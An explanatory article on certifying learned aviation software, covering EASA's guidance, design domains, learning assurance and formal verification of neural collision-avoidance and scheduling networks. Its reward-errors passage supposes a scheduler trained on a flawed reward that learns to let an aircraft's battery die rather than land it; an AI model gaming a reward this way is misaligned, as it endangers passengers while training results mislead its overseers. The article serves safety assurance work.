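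Aircraft makers already reason this way about parts they cannot fully inspect. An inspector cannot measure the strength of a glued joint without breaking it, so the manufacturer breaks sample joints and then keeps the surface preparation, temperature and pressure at the values that produced strong samples. Inspectors accept later joints largely because the process stayed within those values.

Most of the argument for certifying the learning process depends on generalisation, meaning good performance on unfamiliar cases. A network with thousands of parameters can fit its training cases almost perfectly and still fail on slightly different ones. EASA considers generalisation one of the topics central to making AI assurance feasible in aviation.

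The framework began in a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, which produced the first proposed guidelines for machine learning in aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. A second joint project followed in 2021. EASA then developed the idea in a series of concept papers, which describe the requirements it expects to set, ahead of any binding rule. The first, from December 2021, dealt with AI that assists people. Issue 02, from March 2024, added AI that works alongside them. Its worked examples include a visual landing guidance system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment on 3 June. It is the first to address either reinforcement learning or AI that acts with little or no human involvement.

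mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an online essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes its aim as bounded and managed uncertainty. EASA concedes that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, because there are too many possible inputs. It asks the developer to declare where the system will work, to show that it works there, and to put safeguards around the rest.

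### Who decides: levels 0 to 3

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority people give them. The level depends on whether a person deals with the system directly, who makes the decision, and whether that person can still overrule it. The table applies the levels, as mefby sets them out, to the arrival scheduler at the two-pad vertiport.

| Level | Division of authority | The arrival scheduler at this level |
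|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI analyses information, with no user contact and no link to a decision | Compiles statistics on past landings |
| 1A | AI sharpens what a person perceives | Highlights aircraft that are low on charge |
| 1B | AI helps a person choose | Suggests landing orders, from which the supervisor picks |
| 2A | AI acts towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | Sends out landing times, any of which the supervisor can cancel |
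| 2B | AI and person share a goal and an understanding of the situation | Works out each plan jointly with the supervisor |
| 3A | AI has full authority, and a remote person steps in when alerted | Runs both pads and calls someone if it meets trouble |
| 3B | AI has full authority and no person takes part | Runs both pads with nobody on call |

EASA measures danger by the assurance level, not by these levels, and expects more evidence as the assurance level rises. A suggestion at Level 1B can therefore need more evidence than an automatic action at Level 2A if people will follow the suggestion without having time to question it. Issue 03 proposes lowering the assurance level by one step for AI that makes an operation safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic.

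The arrival scheduler nominally belongs at Level 2A because a supervisor can cancel any landing time. After a pad closes, however, the scheduler issues a new plan every ten seconds, and fully checking a plan takes thirty. The supervisor can still intervene but doesn't have time to judge when to do so. During these periods, the scheduler works much like a Level 3A system, but without the alerts that Level 3A relies on. An applicant who claims Level 2A would have to show that the supervisor can keep up, or slow the scheduler down until the supervisor can.

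At Level 3, Issue 03 offers two alternatives to having a person watch the system. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system monitors it instead. Both are meant to satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI. Whether monitoring by a machine counts as human oversight is both a legal and an engineering question, and a court may eventually have to decide it.

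### A design domain for the scheduler

When developers cannot trace a learned component's output to a rule, EASA uses the operational design domain to connect that output to evidence. The domain is the declared range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. According to mefby, Issue 03 treats it as a "proxy" for traceability. For example, engineers can say that the scheduler put aircraft 4 ahead of aircraft 2 in conditions for which they have test results, even though they cannot say which requirement led to that decision.

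A domain for the arrival scheduler might look like this. The numbers are invented, but an applicant would have to commit to figures like these.

| Condition | Declared range | Check in service |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Up to 8 inbound aircraft at once and 18 landings an hour | Count of aircraft in the arrival queue |
| Wind at the pads | Mean up to 20 knots, gusts up to 30 knots | Wind sensor beside each pad |
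| Pad closures | One pad closed for up to 60 minutes, with or without warning | Pad sensors and staff reports |
| State of charge | 25 to 90 per cent on joining the queue, reported to within 3 percentage points | Reported value only |
| Position error | Up to 50 metres horizontally, in reports up to 2 seconds old | Age of each report, and a second position source if one exists |

Some combinations of values are impossible to handle, even though each range looks reasonable alone. Suppose eight aircraft are ready to land, each with 25 per cent charge, when one pad closes. With 90 seconds between landings, the eighth lands ten and a half minutes after the first. If an aircraft circling in wing-borne flight uses one percentage point of charge a minute, the eighth lands with 14.5 per cent, well below the 20 per cent the operator wants. No scheduler, learned or otherwise, could land all eight above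 20 per cent.

The domain therefore needs a condition that links the rows. Rank the waiting aircraft from lowest charge to highest and land them in that order. The aircraft in place *k* waits 1.5(*k* − 1) minutes, so its charge *c*ₖ, in per cent, must satisfy

*c*ₖ ≥ 20 + 1.5(*k* − 1).

At 25 per cent each, four aircraft meet this condition and a fifth does not. If the reported charge may be 3 points too high, the 20 becomes 23, and only two aircraft qualify. The condition also has to hold while both pads are open, because a pad can close without warning. The vertiport would therefore have to turn some aircraft away before anything had gone wrong, and an operator might discover this only by writing the domain down.

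The scheduler also needs a fallback for conditions outside its domain. If gusts reach 35 knots, it could stop accepting new arrivals and hand the aircraft already waiting to a simple program that lands them in order of charge. Software can detect the gusts through a wind sensor, but it cannot detect a wrong state of charge from the reported value alone, so the scheduler may be outside its domain and still pass every check.

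Even a perfectly monitored domain gives weaker assurance than a traced requirement, because it shows only that a case resembles those in which the software did well, not what the software must do in that case. How much assurance this gives depends on how closely the tests cover the domain and how abruptly the network's behaviour can change between tested points.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the whole system to the smallest component, and tests run up the right. EASA adds a second V, making a W. The first V produces and checks a trained model, and the second turns that model into working software and checks it again. Issue 03 calls the part that contains the learned model an AI constituent. From outside, it behaves like an ordinary component, so the surrounding system can go through the usual process.

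Before any of this starts, the applicant describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethical risks. EASA expects the full analysis for every system, however minor. For the scheduler, the safety assessment would identify hazards such as two aircraft converging on one pad or an aircraft running short of charge. The results become requirements for the AI constituent, which must plan no gap below 90 seconds and no landing below 20 per cent charge, and must return each plan within two seconds. The applicant also defines the design domain at this stage.

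In the next step, data management, the developer collects records of approaches, winds, pad closures and battery use, and has to show that they are correct, complete and representative. A clock that runs four seconds fast on one pad would corrupt every recorded gap, so someone has to check the clocks. Complete data cover the whole domain, while representative data contain conditions in the proportions expected at the vertiport. These two goals conflict, because a representative set contains very few pad closures in gusty wind. A careful developer would keep two test sets, one in realistic proportions to estimate how often the scheduler errs and one full of rare combinations to find out what kinds of errors it makes.

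The developer then fixes the learning plan: the type and size of network, the training method, how long to train and what result counts as a pass. Setting the pass mark in advance guards against the temptation to lower it after a long and expensive training run. After training, the developer tests the model on cases it did not use in training. For the scheduler, the developer should also test for instability. An aircraft approaching at 30 metres a second covers 50 metres in under two seconds, so shifting its reported position by that much should rarely change the landing order. If it often does, the network is reacting to noise.

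The second V begins when engineers move the model to the ground computer that will run it. *CoDANN II* (2021), from EASA's second project with Daedalean, treats it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees survive this move. They might not if the ground computer stores numbers with less precision. For example, if the network scores one landing order 4.1037 and another 4.1035, both scores may round to the same value, and the computer may pick a different order from the one that passed the tests. The developer therefore repeats the tests on the ground computer. People who did not build the model also check the data and the training records, and the last tests compare the whole scheduler with the original requirements.

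Throughout, the developer has to keep enough information to explain the scheduler's outputs. EASA separates what a user needs from what an engineer or accident investigator needs. The supervisor might see "aircraft 4 first, lowest charge", while an investigator would want the recorded inputs, the version of the network and the scores of the rejected plans. The network computes a score from all its inputs together, so if a separate program writes the short explanation afterwards, it may give a plausible reason that had little to do with the choice.

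### When a simulator replaces the dataset

In supervised learning, people provide examples with the right answers attached. A reviewer can check whether the label on a runway image marks the runway. Reinforcement learning has no such labels. A scheduler learning to handle six aircraft converging on one pad isn't given the correct landing times. It tries some in a simulator, and a reward function scores the result.

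According to Ribeiro and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, an agent that learns through interaction alone is harder to certify because its actions are often unpredictable and each results from a combination of many weights that mean little individually. For small problems, the exact solver used in conventional scheduling can provide some of the correct answers needed for comparison. A developer could take thousands of snapshots of situations with six aircraft, solve each one, and measure how much more delay the learned plan causes than the exact solution. However, this tests each plan at only one moment, and a good scheduler must also keep options open for the next ten minutes.

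The training data also change as the policy changes. Once a scheduler has learned to land aircraft early, few aircraft drop to 12 per cent charge during training, so it is trained on few such cases. In service, a faulty battery report could hide an aircraft's low charge until late in its approach, and the scheduler would then have to handle a situation that was rare in its training.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, an assurance case study, describes a closely related system, an agent that learned in a simulated environment called BluebirdDT. The agent observes the positions of the aircraft in a sector, and its reward covers several goals, including safe separation. For a trial, its developers fixed the policy and applied it to live traffic data, without letting it talk to pilots. During training, the agent picks actions at random from probabilities that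 its network computes. An applicant would have to state whether the certified version still does this, because a version that does could give different instructions in two identical situations.

**Simulator validity.** The scheduler learns about wind, batteries and pilots only from the simulator, so an error there becomes an error in the policy. Suppose the scheduler plans gaps of 110 seconds to protect the 90-second minimum. In the simulator, actual gaps vary around the plan with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. If they follow a bell curve, about 0.6 per cent are too short. If the standard deviation at the real vertiport is 12 seconds, 4.8 per cent are too short, nearly eight times as many. Training tends to exploit such an error, because the policy settles on the shortest gap that scores well in the simulator.

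Even a simulator with correct averages can underestimate how often several aircraft are late together. If each of six aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of arriving late and the simulator draws each delay separately, all six will be late once in a million times. But one line of gusts can delay all of them, so the true figure could be close to one in ten. A developer could find errors like this by running the simulator with the conditions of a real day and comparing the simulated landings with the actual ones. A new vertiport has no such days to compare, so the applicant would at first have to use records from heliports or other cities and argue that they apply.

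The simulator also becomes part of the safety evidence. A simulator used for training and most of the testing should be scrutinized almost as closely as the scheduler, by the same logic that EASA applies to unverified AI tools. A second simulator, written by a different team and used only for testing, would catch some mistakes, but both teams might make the same wrong assumption about the wind.

A long simulation can contain very few of the cases that matter. Suppose that a pad closes once every 200 hours, strong gusts blow 2 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of arrival queues include an aircraft low on charge. If these events are independent, 100,000 simulated hours, or more than eleven years of continuous operation, would contain 500 closures, about ten of them during strong gusts. The chance of even one closure with both strong gusts and an aircraft low on charge would be roughly 40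 per cent.

Developers can and should create such cases on purpose, but knowing when they have created enough is harder. Dividing the domain into nine traffic counts, five wind bands, three pad states, four charge bands and three position-error bands gives 1,620 combinations, which a simulator can easily run. But this grid gives every aircraft the same charge and ignores timing. A pad that closes when an aircraft is 20 seconds from landing poses a different problem from one that closes two minutes earlier. A developer can therefore report full coverage of the grid and still have missed a sequence of events that makes the scheduler fail.

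**Reward errors.** The reward serves partly as a requirement, so a mistake in it is a mistake in the specification. The simple reward set out earlier, *r* = −*D* − 20*S* − 5*B*, contains a mistake because its battery term *B* counts only aircraft that land. Landing an aircraft with 8 per cent charge, 12 percentage points below the 20 per cent mark, reduces the reward by 60 points. Suppose the simulator deletes an aircraft whose battery is empty, because the programmer never decided what should happen to it. Holding the aircraft for the eight minutes until then reduces the reward by only 8 points, one for each minute of delay. The scheduler would learn to let the aircraft run out of power and crash, because that scores 52 points more than landing it.

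An engineer could fix this in an afternoon by adding a large penalty for an empty battery, but the flaw would be hard to notice because the training curve would look excellent. Tests should therefore use the simulator's records to count short gaps, low-charge landings and aircraft that never landed, and should never use the reward as their measure. Someone who did not write the reward should also work through cases by hand to check whether it ranks outcomes as the safety requirements do.

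Training starts from random parameters and uses random traffic, so two runs of the same process produce two different schedulers. They may have the same average delay but behave differently when a pad closes. A developer would normally train several and keep the one that tests best, which makes its measured failure rate too low. Suppose ten schedulers all have a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, and each is tested on its own set of 10,000 scenarios. The average scheduler will fail 50 of them, but the best of the ten will fail only about 39 by luck alone, a measured rate of 0.39 per cent. The developer therefore needs a fresh set of scenarios for the final test.

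This variation also weakens the comparison with glued joints. Engineers can learn about an eleventh joint by breaking ten samples because a controlled process makes joints that are nearly alike. Policies from a controlled training process may behave differently from one another, at least in rare situations. The regulator can address this by testing and approving one particular set of parameters and requiring new tests after each retraining. Approval then depends largely on tests of the product rather than on the process.

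*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing assurance method for machine learning, into an iterative way of building an assurance argument in which each safety claim rests on stated evidence. Its worked example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. Vertiport scheduling is very different, since the scheduler directs many aircraft at once and cannot stop any of them while it computes a decision.

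### The rules cover supervised learning first

European rule-making does not yet cover reinforcement learning. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026. EASA had still not replied to them in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

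EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would extend the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation, but it has not appeared. As of 2 December, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed three numbered proposals for the year, on aerodromes, international environmental standards and large aeroplanes, in that order.

That second proposal matters a good deal to vertiports. EASA's plan for the whole task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the rules it intends to amend, including those for air taxis, aerodromes and drone traffic services, and the regulation that determines whether air traffic equipment needs a certificate or only a declaration. Until EASA amends them, developers can find out what good evidence looks like in general, but not which evidence they must provide for a ground-based scheduler.

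The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is part of the reason for this work. It sets requirements for high-risk AI, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements mostly do not apply directly to aircraft and air traffic equipment. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that they are taken into account in aviation's own rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. A developer should therefore be able to deal with one aviation authority and avoid a second approval under general AI law.

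In June 2026 the EU changed both laws again with a regulation that postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A briefing from Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) describes the proposed aviation changes as minor and meant to help apply those duties consistently.

The industry standard is also late. The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing it as a single document, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its target date slipped from June to 31 December 2026, and the committee's page on the EUROCAE website, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft in late October. By 30 June 2027, the committee plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Methods for filling those gaps would still have to be developed, so an agreed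 industry standard for learned schedulers is unlikely before 2028 and may take longer.

Proposed Issue 03 is so far the only one of these documents that addresses reinforcement learning, and it is not binding. Comments on it closed on 12 August. Applicants do not have to wait for the final rules, however. EASA reported in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design. The maker of an aircraft with a learned separation policy can take this route, but it is slow and uncertain because each applicant has to negotiate what evidence to provide. The FAA prefers to work case by case, and wants to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules.

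### A sound process and an unknown failure rate

Critics object that a developer can follow every step of this process and still not know how often the scheduler will fail. Good data, a careful plan and independent reviewers make a bad result less likely, but nobody can calculate an hourly failure rate from them. A regulator who has set a numerical target would be accepting evidence that the developer was careful in place of evidence that the scheduler meets the target.

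Defenders of certifying the learning process reply that meeting every DO-178C objective at level A does not yield a failure rate for the software either. Regulators accept disciplined development instead of a failure rate for hand-written code, and defenders see no principled reason to refuse it for a trained network.

Learning assurance can provide an estimate of the failure rate, which DO-178C does not. Suppose the scheduler is tested on 15,000 new scenarios, each covering one hour of traffic, and 15 of them contain a short gap or a low-charge landing. The observed rate is 0.1 per cent, and standard statistics give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.15 per cent, or roughly one hour in 650. This calculation accounts for bad luck in the choice of scenarios, but not for a simulator that models wind incorrectly or a mix of scenarios unlike the vertiport's actual operations.

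The reply is correct, but it shows only that the two methods share a weakness. DO-178C and its predecessors have governed airliner software since the 1980s, so regulators can judge the process by the long record of the software it produced. Learning assurance has no comparable record. Conventional steps also remove specific mistakes. A tester who finds code that no test exercises can ask what it is for, and the programmer can delete it. A developer who finds a bad landing order can retrain the network, but cannot identify the part that caused it or be sure that retraining has not created another fault.

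How far evidence about the learning process can support certification depends on what else protects the aircraft. If a small conventional program checks every plan from the arrival scheduler, one bad proposal in several hundred hours may be tolerable, and evidence about data and training could reasonably make up the rest of the safety case. A flight-control policy that acts many times a second with no backup would need far stronger evidence than any process for training networks can yet provide.

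## The case for mathematical proof of a policy's behaviour

Testing shows what a learned policy does only at the inputs someone tried. Supporters of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves, want evidence about every input in a region. The example's separation policy has 20 inputs, so testing every combination of just ten values for each would take 10²⁰ tests. At a million tests a second, this would take about three million years, and the network could still behave incorrectly between the tested values. If the network is small enough, a proof can cover the whole region in seconds.

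Cofer (2023), of the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, proposed in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify for any assurance level, even A. Developers would have to use formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense testing to show that the network has no unintended behaviour. The proposal left networks that interpret images for later. Collins had just finished a joint project with EASA on using formal methods to meet some of the agency's learning-assurance objectives, so mathematical proof is compatible with EASA's process. For example, a verifier might prove that small position errors never change a scheduler's landing order, which a developer following that process would otherwise test.

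### A two-neuron policy, checked by hand

A verifier takes a trained network and a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in that region. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

Most verifiers were built for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is "on" when its input is positive, and passes that input through unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose lowest value over a region is easy to find. The whole network is made up of such formulas, each applying to a different part of the input space.

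Take a toy separation policy with two inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first, *x*₁, is how far the gap to the aircraft ahead has fallen below the limit, and *x*₂ is how fast the gap is closing. The output *y* is the reduction in speed, so a negative *y* means speeding up:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

An engineer wants to prove that *y* ≥ 0 for all these inputs, which would mean the policy never speeds up towards an aircraft that is already too close.

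The simplest method calculates the range of each unit in the network from the ranges of its inputs. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, so *h*₁ does too. The difference lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on *y* is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the proof fails. But *h*₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and *h*₂ is 1 only when *x*₁ is 1. No input meets both conditions, so the property may still hold.

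A better form of bound propagation keeps the inputs in the formulas. In this region, *h*₁ always equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, because the sum is never negative. The second unit can be on or off, but a straight line bounds it from above: *h*₂ ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2. Substituting both gives

*y* ≥ ½*x*₁ + 1½*x*₂ − ½,

which is never below −½. This bound is tighter than −1 but still too loose.

The verifier splits the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second unit is on and *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the unit is off and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. Neither result can be negative, and the two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

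Suppose the engineer also wants the policy to slow the aircraft noticeably, with *y* ≥ 0.5, whenever *x*₁ ≥ 0.5. In the first case *y* is 2*x*₂, which is zero at *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0. In this counterexample, the aircraft is far too close but getting no closer. The policy does not change the aircraft's speed, so the gap never reopens.

Only one of the two units needed a split. Splitting all 128 hidden units of the example's separation policy would create far too many cases, so verifiers rely on bounds to settle most units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

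### Collision-avoidance networks since 2017

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu, the version of the FAA's ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. The system's lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified avionics, so researchers had trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs.

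The verifier Reluplex starts with trial values for all the network's units and repairs inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repeated repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough, because bounds on the values then settled the rest. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems in at most 93 seconds each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved only three within the limit of four hours per problem. Realistic properties took Reluplex much longer.

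| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proof for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proof for all | 7.8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5.4 hours |
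| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

These questions are now easy for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each decided all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Faster hardware explains part of the gain, but the methods have also improved. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits cases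 when the bounds are too loose, much as in the toy example. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run it from a commercial toolbox.

The competition's largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but each covers only small changes to the pixels of a single image, while an ACAS Xu property covers every encounter of a certain kind. Size also doesn't reliably predict difficulty. The best tool decided only 38 of 60 properties of other image networks, many of them chosen because they were hard. Collins supplied a more practical test, with networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, and seven tools decided all 62 of its properties.

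Verifiers have bugs too. In the main part of the competition, the organisers recorded wrong or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools, including one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. There may be more errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

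The long-term goal is for every verification tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would matter more to a regulator than faster tools. The checker could be small and conventional, and it would not matter whether a person or a language model had written the verifier. Rounding would remain a problem because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while flight computers round their results. A property that holds by a tiny margin in theory might fail on board, so engineers should prove that it holds by a larger margin.

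### From one command to a whole flight

All these properties concern which command the network gives for certain inputs in a single evaluation. The toy policy never speeds up when the gap is short, but it might still slow down too late. To rule out a collision, the proof must also cover how the aircraft responds to each command and what the network commands next, until the encounter ends. Engineers call this cycle of commands and motion the closed loop.

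Bak and Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks in closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They made assumptions that favoured the system, namely perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally with no vertical separation.

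They divided all possible near collisions into about 1.3 million groups and worked backwards from each one. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the necessary command. They repeated this step until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, a distance at which the system is not yet active. If the aircraft got that far apart, the system can fly from a normal start into a near collision. To keep the number of positions finite, they rounded the inputs before the networks received them.

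The method usually found such a path in less than a minute. The original, unrounded networks failed in the same situations. In one case, a faster intruder was catching up from behind, and the aircraft was already moving out of its way when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

Random simulation found far fewer of these failures. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant vertical separation contained 17 near collisions on average. When vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The simulations also missed the failures at high speeds. The networks were an early research prototype, however, so the result is not evidence against the ACAS Xu logic that an industry committee later standardised.

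Bak and Tran could prove safety over narrower ranges. With the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the proof covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Those speeds are close to the speed of sound, so the result is no use for air taxis. With the two speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second (118 and 110 knots), the proof took a minute, but real traffic doesn't hold two exact speeds. Both proofs apply only to the version that rounds its inputs. A manufacturer could fly that version, which may appeal to certification authorities because it behaves like a very large lookup table.

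Most closed-loop tools use forward reachability analysis. They start from a set of possible states and calculate a set certain to contain every state the system could reach one step later. Suppose an aircraft is 300 to 320 metres behind another and closing at 4 to 6 metres a second. A verifier has proved that, while the gap is closing, the policy cuts the closing speed by 1 to 2 metres a second every second. For simplicity, the speed changes only at the end of each second.

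| Time | Gap (metres) | Closing speed (metres a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 to 320 | 4 to 6 |
| After 1 second | 294 to 316 | 2 to 5 |
| After 2 seconds | 289 to 314 | 0 to 4 |

In the worst case, the closing speed falls from 6 to 0 in six seconds, and the gap shrinks by 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 metres, so it never drops below 279 metres. If the required minimum is 250 metres, this proves the manoeuvre safe for every starting point in the set.

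The ranges in the table get wider with each step, partly because the calculation allows combinations that cannot occur together. Over a long manoeuvre, they may grow to include a collision that no real flight could reach. Starting with narrower ranges helps. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) guaranteed safety in every scenario it examined, using five ACAS Xu networks and the logic that switches between them. This result is compatible with Bak and Tran's because it covers chosen scenarios, whereas they searched the whole operating range. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed the closed loop as a standard benchmark, but the main ACAS Xu test in the 2026 competition still uses single evaluations.

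Another approach checks only the boundary between safe and unsafe states. In *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) applied it to a Boeing network using Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, has two hidden layers of 64 units, like the separation policy in the example. It steers an aircraft the size of a Cessna Caravan to keep it at least 2,000 metres from an intruder. The researchers checked whether the commanded turn would let the distance shrink when the two aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. They excluded cases in which no permitted turn could prevent this.

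The researchers sampled intruder angles from 0 to 180 degrees and found a violation at every one. In Cofer's summary, the aircraft does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. The network also failed to behave as expected in five of six typical encounters, including a head-on approach, and passed only when the aircraft were flying side by side in the same direction. They suspected that training had rarely reached the 2,000-metre boundary.

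Dropping slightly below 2,000 metres is still far from a collision, and some of the violations may never occur in flight. But this network had already flown in a controlled experiment with two real aeroplanes. Its developers could also train it on the counterexamples, so verification is useful even when the proof fails.

Flight control is harder still because the calculated set can grow at each step, and a ten-second manoeuvre at 100 commands a second has 1,000 steps. Researchers therefore look for a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number, like energy, that is lowest at the desired state. If every command reduces that number, the aircraft settles there, and the verifier has to check only one step from every state.

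In the 2026 competition, two tools proved or disproved all 80 such properties for a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, and 68 of them held. The network has six inputs and 275 parameters. It includes a second small network trained to imitate the quadrotor's motion, so the proofs apply to that imitation. Three tools also proved or disproved all 12 properties of neural safety certificates, which are related to control barrier functions and mark out states the controller must never leave. The systems involved have two to six state variables. An eVTOL aircraft needs twelve just for its position, attitude and rates of motion, and more for rotor speeds, wind or the battery.

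### Proving a timetable

For an arrival scheduler, engineers can prove properties of the timetable rather than of the network. Such a proof can cover events further in the future than the small program that checks each plan can.

Suppose a vertiport closes while five aircraft are flying to it. Two neighbouring vertiports have three free places each, but four of the aircraft can reach only the nearer one. The fourth of these has nowhere to land, even though there are six free places for five aircraft, so the schedule should not have let it take off when it did.

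A method by Wei and colleagues checks before departure whether a schedule would remain safe after an unexpected closure. According to He, Wang and Li (2025), in *Urban Air Mobility*, its conditions are both necessary and sufficient, so a schedule passes if and only if it has room for every diverted aircraft. The method allows for uncertain travel times and handles networks of up to 1,000 vehicles.

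Assigning aircraft to landing places is fast to compute because of the structure of the problem. The solution must be in whole numbers, which normally requires the branching search of mixed-integer programming. Here the constraints form a unimodular matrix, so the problem has a whole-number solution even when fractions are allowed, and ordinary linear programming is enough to find it.

Like the plan checker, the method works for any scheduler, learned or not, and depends on accurate inputs. For example, if headwinds push travel times outside the assumed range, an aircraft may be unable to reach its assigned alternative.

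He and colleagues also describe a method by Bharadwaj and colleagues that divides responsibility between "vertihubs", which manage local airspace, and vertiports, which oversee vehicle operations. Each has a contract that states what it may assume about the others and what it must guarantee. For the two-pad vertiport, the hub might guarantee at least 45 seconds between arrivals, and the vertiport might guarantee a free pad for each one. Software generates a controller for each part from its contract, a technique called reactive synthesis. If every part meets its contract, the whole system is safe, and nobody has to analyse all the traffic at once.

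The contracts must cover failures as well as normal operation. When one pad closes, the vertiport can accept an aircraft only every 90 seconds, but those already on their way are 45 seconds apart. A contract that covers only normal operation would then offer no protection. One that covers closures might require the hub to keep some holding slots empty all day. Synthesis is also as much an alternative to machine learning as a support for it, because the controllers it generates contain no learned component.

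### Graphs, attention and several aircraft

The best results so far involve small ReLU networks and two aircraft, but researchers now often train schedulers and separation policies that do not fit that description.

A graph neural network such as the University at Buffalo's scheduler accepts a varying number of aircraft. A verifier needs a fixed number of inputs, so a proof for six aircraft does not cover seven, and the developer has to repeat the proof for every number of aircraft in the design domain. Ladner and colleagues do not list graph networks among the network types in the 2026 competition.

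Some separation policies use attention layers to weigh the importance of nearby aircraft. These layers multiply quantities that all depend on the inputs and apply exponentials, so fixing units as on or off no longer leaves a linear formula, and verifiers have to use looser bounds. The competition's vision transformers, which rely on attention, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, so its additional proofs need checking.

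Rounding the inputs, as Bak and Tran did, works for any type of network because it only requires running the network on every possible rounded input. However, the number of possible inputs grows quickly with the number of aircraft. Describing two aircraft takes five numbers: the distance between them, two angles and two speeds. With 20 values for each, there are 3.2 million combinations. Each additional aircraft adds four numbers, so six aircraft take 21, which gives about 2 × 10²⁷ combinations.

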